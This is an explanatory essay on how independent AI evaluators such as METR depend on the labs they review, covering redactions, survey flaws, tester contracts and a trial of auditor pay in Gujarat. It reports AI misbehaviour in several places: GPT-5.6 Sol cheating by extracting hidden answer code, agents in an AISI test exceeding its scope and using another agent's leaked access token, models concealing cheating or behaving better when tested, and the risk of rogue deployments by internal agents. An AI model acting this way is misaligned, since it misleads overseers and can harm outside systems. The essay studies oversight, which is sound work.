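There is no formula for turning this evidence into a risk level, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much weight Anthropic gives each piece. METR complained that the weights were often unclear. It wanted Anthropic to state which findings would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong.

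The reports have since grown longer. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the one from August 2026 is 186 pages. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the company has considered the right threats. In the same section, Claude, the product being assessed, reviews the assessment.

Anthropic also sets the thresholds, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it rewrote two of them before the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may significantly help threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be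 better, but a hiring vendor cannot rewrite the four-fifths rule.

### The first two reviews

METR reviewed the pilot report from 20 August to 28 October 2025. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy.

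METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that it was withholding nothing researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. To check them, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which is slight reassurance. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used to train its newer models.

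METR's questions led to one correction. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found signs that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had no way to find this error itself, so it depended on Anthropic to recheck its own work and admit the mistake.

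The redactions were small and covered technical details of training and the state of internal research. Anthropic marked each one in the public text. METR thought they were justified and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. However, METR said at the time that its own practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version had three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some problems. The fixes improved the report, but readers could no longer see everything that had been wrong with it. METR handled this better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the February version and a revised one, and recommended the first review to readers.

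For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic provided the five passages it had redacted, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR judged that publishing the redacted passages would harm Anthropic somewhat and add little to public understanding, although Anthropic could safely have published part of one. METR agreed that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible".

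METR still had two major objections. Claude might have recognised some tests as tests and behaved better in them, and Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, mainly a small survey of its own staff. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR dropped some of its objections after private correspondence with Anthropic, so it had seen a stronger case than the public had. In the same correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments, which tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published results indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

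### The survey of sixteen employees

The same survey was central to METR's next review, in May 2026. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had estimated a "very low" risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Claude already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests in this area, so the tests could no longer rule much out. Instead, the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

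METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* focuses on one survey question, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%, though only the 1% estimates would support a rating of "very low".

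The wording also encouraged reassuring answers. Employees first read that the survey was a main input on whether the model had reached a dangerous level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as it had found in randomised trials with software developers.

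Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either become more pessimistic about the model on reflection or been thinking of a different or easier threshold. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it warned that people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than in a survey.

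Contacting only those five also biases the result, even if every correction is right, because it corrects mistakes in only one direction. Some of the 11 who gave the reassuring answer could have misread the question too, but nobody went back to check with them.

After the follow-up, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. METR said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. The difference is small, but readers could not have detected it from the published report. METR knew only because Anthropic had told it about that employee.

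METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate its research, but partial automation could also be dangerous. Research could speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code and ran and analysed every experiment while people only set the direction.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. Most of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its report in February, so readers at the time had to take the rating on trust.

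The review was also slow relative to the pace of releases. It began on 6 March, and on 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review, one addressing the report as it stood and one anticipating corrections. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR can work faster, but it then has less evidence to examine. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days of access for its own tests (METR, 2026).

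METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also asked for measures that would show acceleration earlier, such as the company's gains in algorithmic efficiency and its research spending.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

The acceleration of AI progress became the main issue in the August 2026 report, which covered the state of Anthropic's models on 15 July. One warning threshold in the company's policy is met when the pace of progress doubles, so that models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two. AI must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

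Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

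The public wording was literally true, but a reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3 and would not have guessed that Anthropic was 1.5% short of its own threshold, on a measure with a much larger margin of error. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

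METR reviewed the report's section on misaligned models separately and in less depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight".

Even so, the August report disclosed facts unflattering to Anthropic. The Next Web led its coverage with one of them, that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs, was surprised by how many such facts Anthropic volunteered, and thought better of the company on balance. Mowshowitz added that this judgement depends on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst.

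### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure the acceleration for themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

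METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

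METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. But labs also use computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand this too as AI made its researchers more productive, because they would have had more ideas to test and needed more computing power to test them. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did expand it in proportion to researchers' productivity, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half.

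Outsiders can't do much to settle this disagreement, because the public version does not break down AI's contribution by stage of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

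### Redactions and vetoes

Anthropic had some control over every one of these METR texts, but it used that control very differently in November.

| METR's text | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Review of the automated R&D section, May 2026 | Redact text or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing |
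| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Redact text or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

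The table cannot show whether Anthropic has ever vetoed a review, because a vetoed review would not be in it. METR had some protection in the May review because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked why if nothing had appeared.

The subject of the November assessment probably explains much of the change. Anyone with access to a released model can test what it can do, so the earlier reviews could rely on public evidence. But only the company itself knows how quickly it is improving its methods, and its rivals want to find out. Anthropic's stated reason is therefore credible, and a lab worried about a dangerous race has a good reason not to help other labs move faster. The same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, however, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

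METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the topics it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are far better than silent omission, but the public must still trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published evidence does. That may be right, but METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

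### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus, or S-1 filing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

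On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and expressly not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

Relying on expectations makes sense for a warning threshold. Anthropic explained in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which change only after the event. By the time faster progress shows up in a model's benchmark scores, the research behind that model is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would get its warning late.

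But forecasts are harder to check than past results, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Forecasts are also among the things METR could not publish. The day before, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about a trend.

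METR's work may have prompted the change. The timing fits, and Anthropic had presumably read METR's draft by 2 November, since it had to decide on the redactions. But Anthropic did not give METR's work as its reason, and its own forecasts may have been reason enough.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company's plans for this stage include ambitious security research and risk reports subject to external review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. As of the 10 November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

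### Who can demand an outside review

Anthropic's rules allow the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors, to demand an outside audit of a risk report, so the decision is not left entirely to management. The Trust had not demanded one when The Next Web covered the August report. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

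Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR presumably meets the financial requirements. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because it cannot do this kind of work unless a lab gives it access, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

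Staff can act as a further check if they can read what the public cannot. Anthropic shared the text redacted from its 2025 pilot report with its Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly, and METR, so an engineer who knew that a redacted passage was false could have objected. METR asked whether anyone had, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of employees alleging breaches of its policy related to sabotage.

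### What depended on Anthropic's cooperation

METR's most damaging findings, including the miscounted survey response and the private estimate of nearly two, came from documents and answers that Anthropic provided. A lab that showed its reviewers less would have looked better, so the number of published criticisms is a poor measure of which lab is least honest.

The first account of training pressure, the summary of the survey and the phrase "less than a factor of 2", all later corrected, made Anthropic's position look safer than the fuller evidence did. The flawed experiment on side tasks, however, made the model look more dangerous than it probably was. Four cases are too few to establish a bias, and reviewers may look harder for errors that favour the company. But the experiments on accountants showed that a bias can exist without anyone lying.

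A developer can also stop cooperating partway through a review. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the autumn assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this but had no power to make Anthropic continue.

The assessment also raised a more familiar conflict. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This was sensible, although a cooling-off period would have prevented the problem.

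Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report, and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let people the company did not choose see the redacted evidence, without publishing it for competitors to use. But it might also make other labs more reluctant to invite METR to review them, unless the law required every lab to open its records on the same terms.

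## The terms on which frontier labs admit outside testers

When Anthropic dropped one of METR's checks halfway through the autumn assessment, METR could at least tell the public. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, METR had agreed to keep quiet if a lab pulled out. The pilot still gave METR more access and editorial freedom than its previous work with labs.

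### METR's pilot with four labs

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. No product launch had to wait for the result, so METR avoided the time pressure of testing just before release.

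METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR assessed four labs. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons through a problem. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each lab. The labs decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

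METR concluded that the four labs' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. No lab would choose to publicize the first conclusion, but none of them could veto it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor corrections and additions in response.

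The labs had more control over the evidence, because they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It calls this a subjective judgement and acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. Readers of the four-lab report therefore have to rely on METR's view of which redactions mattered, whereas Anthropic had marked every redaction in its own 2025 pilot report.

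A lab could also leave without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. Because approval came after the private reports, a lab could apparently read METR's criticisms and then withdraw. The public report names four participants, but readers cannot tell from it whether a fifth lab joined and left.

Quiet exits could make the public report misleading. Suppose eight labs join such an exercise and four of them have a serious weakness. If two of those four leave after reading their private reports, the public report covers six labs, and only a third of them have the weakness instead of half. If METR announced the departures, readers could ask the two labs why they had left. The labs would have to answer, though the reason might be innocent, such as a fear of leaks or a shortage of staff. But some labs might never have joined a pilot they could not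 leave quietly, and then METR would have learned nothing about them.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on strong relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot, including the quiet exit, and smaller judgements, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the labs on capabilities or safety.

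A reader who commented on the report's summary took this to mean that METR had held back criticism to preserve relationships. That reading goes slightly further than METR's own account, since any careful author would cut a claim they could not defend. But METR listed the omissions among the effects of its relationships, and the phrase "particularly relevant" is compatible with the kind of unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in accountants. Avoiding comparisons was probably a greater loss to the public than the omissions. Customers, investors and regulators choosing between the labs would want to know which one monitors its agents worst.

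The pilot falls between a commissioned audit and an independent study. The labs did not pay METR and could not block the public report, but each lab decided whether METR could examine it and which confidential facts METR could publish.

### METR's policy on conflicts of interest

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and is funded mainly by donations. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

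That last rule used to be looser. In an undated fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule is an improvement, because a tester that got 40% of its income from one lab's staff could hardly call itself independent of that lab.

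METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

The labs give METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. OpenAI, however, counts free credits as compensation for testers. METR discloses the tokens, so this is mostly a difference in wording, but a reader who saw only "no compensation" could think METR receives nothing from the labs. METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, so a quarrel with a lab could disrupt that work as well as an evaluation.

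With $71 million in new commitments, METR could presumably buy much of its access to public models. But if a lab keeps its best model for internal use, METR cannot buy access and can examine the model only on terms the lab accepts. METR did 12 of the 15 model evaluations on its list in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download and run their models. METR can also test a closed model without the developer's help once it is on sale, and says it occasionally does.

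METR also competes with the labs for staff. Barnes explained that it needs people who understand the latest safety research and might otherwise work at a lab, where pay has risen sharply. Some of them may want a lab job later, as the Anthropic offer to a member of METR's autumn team illustrates. Donations help METR raise salaries, but reviewers still have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible employer.

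In return for access, METR must protect confidential information, which it sorts into six levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the project by a codename. Labs have good reason to want this secrecy. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, though it worked only for public models, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But secrecy also means that fewer colleagues can check the work and that outsiders may not know an evaluation is under way.

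### OpenAI's terms for testers

Most outside testers get less freedom than METR had in the pilot. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers, which few labs have made public. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, citing confidentiality and factual accuracy.

OpenAI's contract restricts testers more than those reasons require. A tester may use its findings for research only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval before publication. The clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract, the tester's own work product, and the output of any model not yet public on the proposed publication date.

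That date matters because a warning is most useful before a launch, when OpenAI could still delay the model or add safeguards, but this is also when the tester most needs OpenAI's permission to speak. Another excerpt, apparently from an agreement with academic researchers, is less restrictive. It lets them publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model without approval, and it ends most other confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets. But if OpenAI changed a model before release because of what a tester found, the exception for public versions would not cover the results from the earlier version.

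METR (2026) worked under similar terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusion or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

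The evaluation shows why that right matters. METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated in more of its attempts than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it counted the cheating:

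| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were confidential, OpenAI could have blocked an alarming conclusion that relied on them. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI would have done so, but because the conclusion was reassuring, readers can't tell from this case.

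OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or credits, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the result. This policy rules out the crudest conflict, a bonus for a clean report, but the hope of being hired again could still influence testers. The policy also would not remove the bias that Moore and colleagues found among advisers paid a flat fee.

The published terms set no minimum time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with several months in the past. Testers' limited resources also contribute to hurried work. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement, apparently from METR's staff, that describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build new tests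 fast enough and to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request.

Labs sometimes accept unwelcome findings. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, after someone at Anthropic suggested it. In a similar exercise, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring systems. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, and METR published reports on them in March and October 2026.

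OpenAI also set a useful precedent with gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download and modify. It had tried to estimate the most harm someone could do by retraining the model, and it asked outside assessors to review its methods because few of them could repeat such large experiments. It then published which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, which readers of most outside evaluations never learn.

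### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A tester can also mislead readers by not disclosing who paid. The best-known AI case concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that measures ability rather than safety. Epoch AI, the research nonprofit that built it, introduced it in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

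OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but until the funding became public, outsiders had little reason to ask whether a lab had seen the answers.

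Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship and any agreement that gives companies access to its data. Its *Funders* page lists work for OpenAI on FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, and two further projects in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. It also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

Epoch AI's disclosure of its funding is much better than none, but it is incomplete. It gives the size of most large donations but not of its contracts, and it may omit contracts under $30,000, so readers cannot work out what share of its income comes from any one lab. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that the gains would help it do more when its work matters most. Those investments give it a financial interest in the industry it measures, even when no lab is paying for the study.

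### Rival labs and government testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts.

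A rival has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to publicise them, roughly the opposite of a paid auditor's conflict. But each lab knew that they were about to publish results about each other's models, which could have encouraged both to be polite. The exchange also covered only public models, and a lab that redacts its rate of progress to keep it from competitors will not invite one of them to measure it.

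Government testers do not sell products or compete for fees. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results that no lab would welcome. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

AISI can also test models with some safeguards off, which shows what the models can do but makes mistakes more dangerous. OpenAI (2026) describes a July 2026 AISI exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and gave the agents live internet access, but did not clearly tell them how they could use it. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol used an access token that another lab's agent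 had left in public view. AISI noticed the activity three days after the test began, stopped the related evaluations and published its own account.

In a separate accident, a model broke into a real website during a test run by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they were offline, but it had configured the test wrongly, and its fictional target shared a name with the real site.

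After these incidents, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it agrees on the scope of tests and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Some tightening seems justified, but the review could also give OpenAI more say over the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous ability. A tester who sees the model only with all its safeguards in place may underestimate what it can do if they fail.

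In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests frontier models. OpenAI worked with it to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. The US government has leverage that METR lacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the government what the models could do before their launch in June 2026, then limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request.

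A government can have other conflicts of interest, such as wanting its own country's labs to stay ahead. It may also keep its reasons secret, in which case the public learns that officials were worried but not what they found.

### Gray Swan's public ranking

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, a public ranking that requires much less cooperation from the labs. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result. If Gray Swan keeps to this, a lab cannot pick the best of several scores, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena.

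InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives results from a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. METR tried to avoid inviting this kind of comparison between named companies in its pilot.

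The large gaps are probably meaningful, but the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks. METR believes that the wording of a task's instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that labs can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair to every model. Independent testing also doesn't solve a problem that METR (2026) described in its February progress report, which is that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

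Gray Swan also has ties to the labs that ranked highest. Co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Anthropic has used Gray Swan's software to test how well Claude resists attacks. Neither tie shows that the ranking is wrong, and Gray Swan would damage its reputation if other testers found very different results. But a reader who sees OpenAI in first place should know about Kolter's role, and private test questions make it harder to rule out an unintended advantage.

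The tracker doesn't need the labs' permission, but this also limits what it can cover. Gray Swan tests models that labs have released, so its ranking doesn't cover the internal agents that METR examined in the pilot or measure how well each lab would notice if one of those agents went rogue.

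## A randomised trial of auditor pay in Gujarat

Nobody can tell what METR would have written about Anthropic if it had not needed the company's cooperation, or whether New York's bias auditors would have reported worse figures if the city had chosen them. Finding out would require sending the same auditors out on different terms and checking their work, as a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat did in 2009 and 2010. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that when factories chose and paid their own auditors, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. A package of reforms cut false readings by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

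### The ordinary system

Since 1996, a court order has required many highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each plant hired a private audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

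On paper, Gujarat's safeguards were stricter than New York City's rules for bias audits. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed their certificates every two years. Team members needed relevant degrees. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

None of this stopped plants from shopping around. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors presumably invented some of their readings. The regulator did not trust the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost.

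### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers assigned 233 of them to a new system by lot, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
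- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks. If an auditor reported 140 units of a pollutant, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −1. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

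The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the trial did not test whether plants would pay the compulsory levy that a permanent system would probably need.

### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The table compares the results. Its figures for all pollutants are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

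| | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

The gap between auditors and back-checks in the first row shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors in the old system probably cheated by reporting readings just under the limit (second row), which let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

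The back-check readings did not bunch under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit to suit them. Some plants were also much cleaner in the back-checks than in their auditors' reports, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

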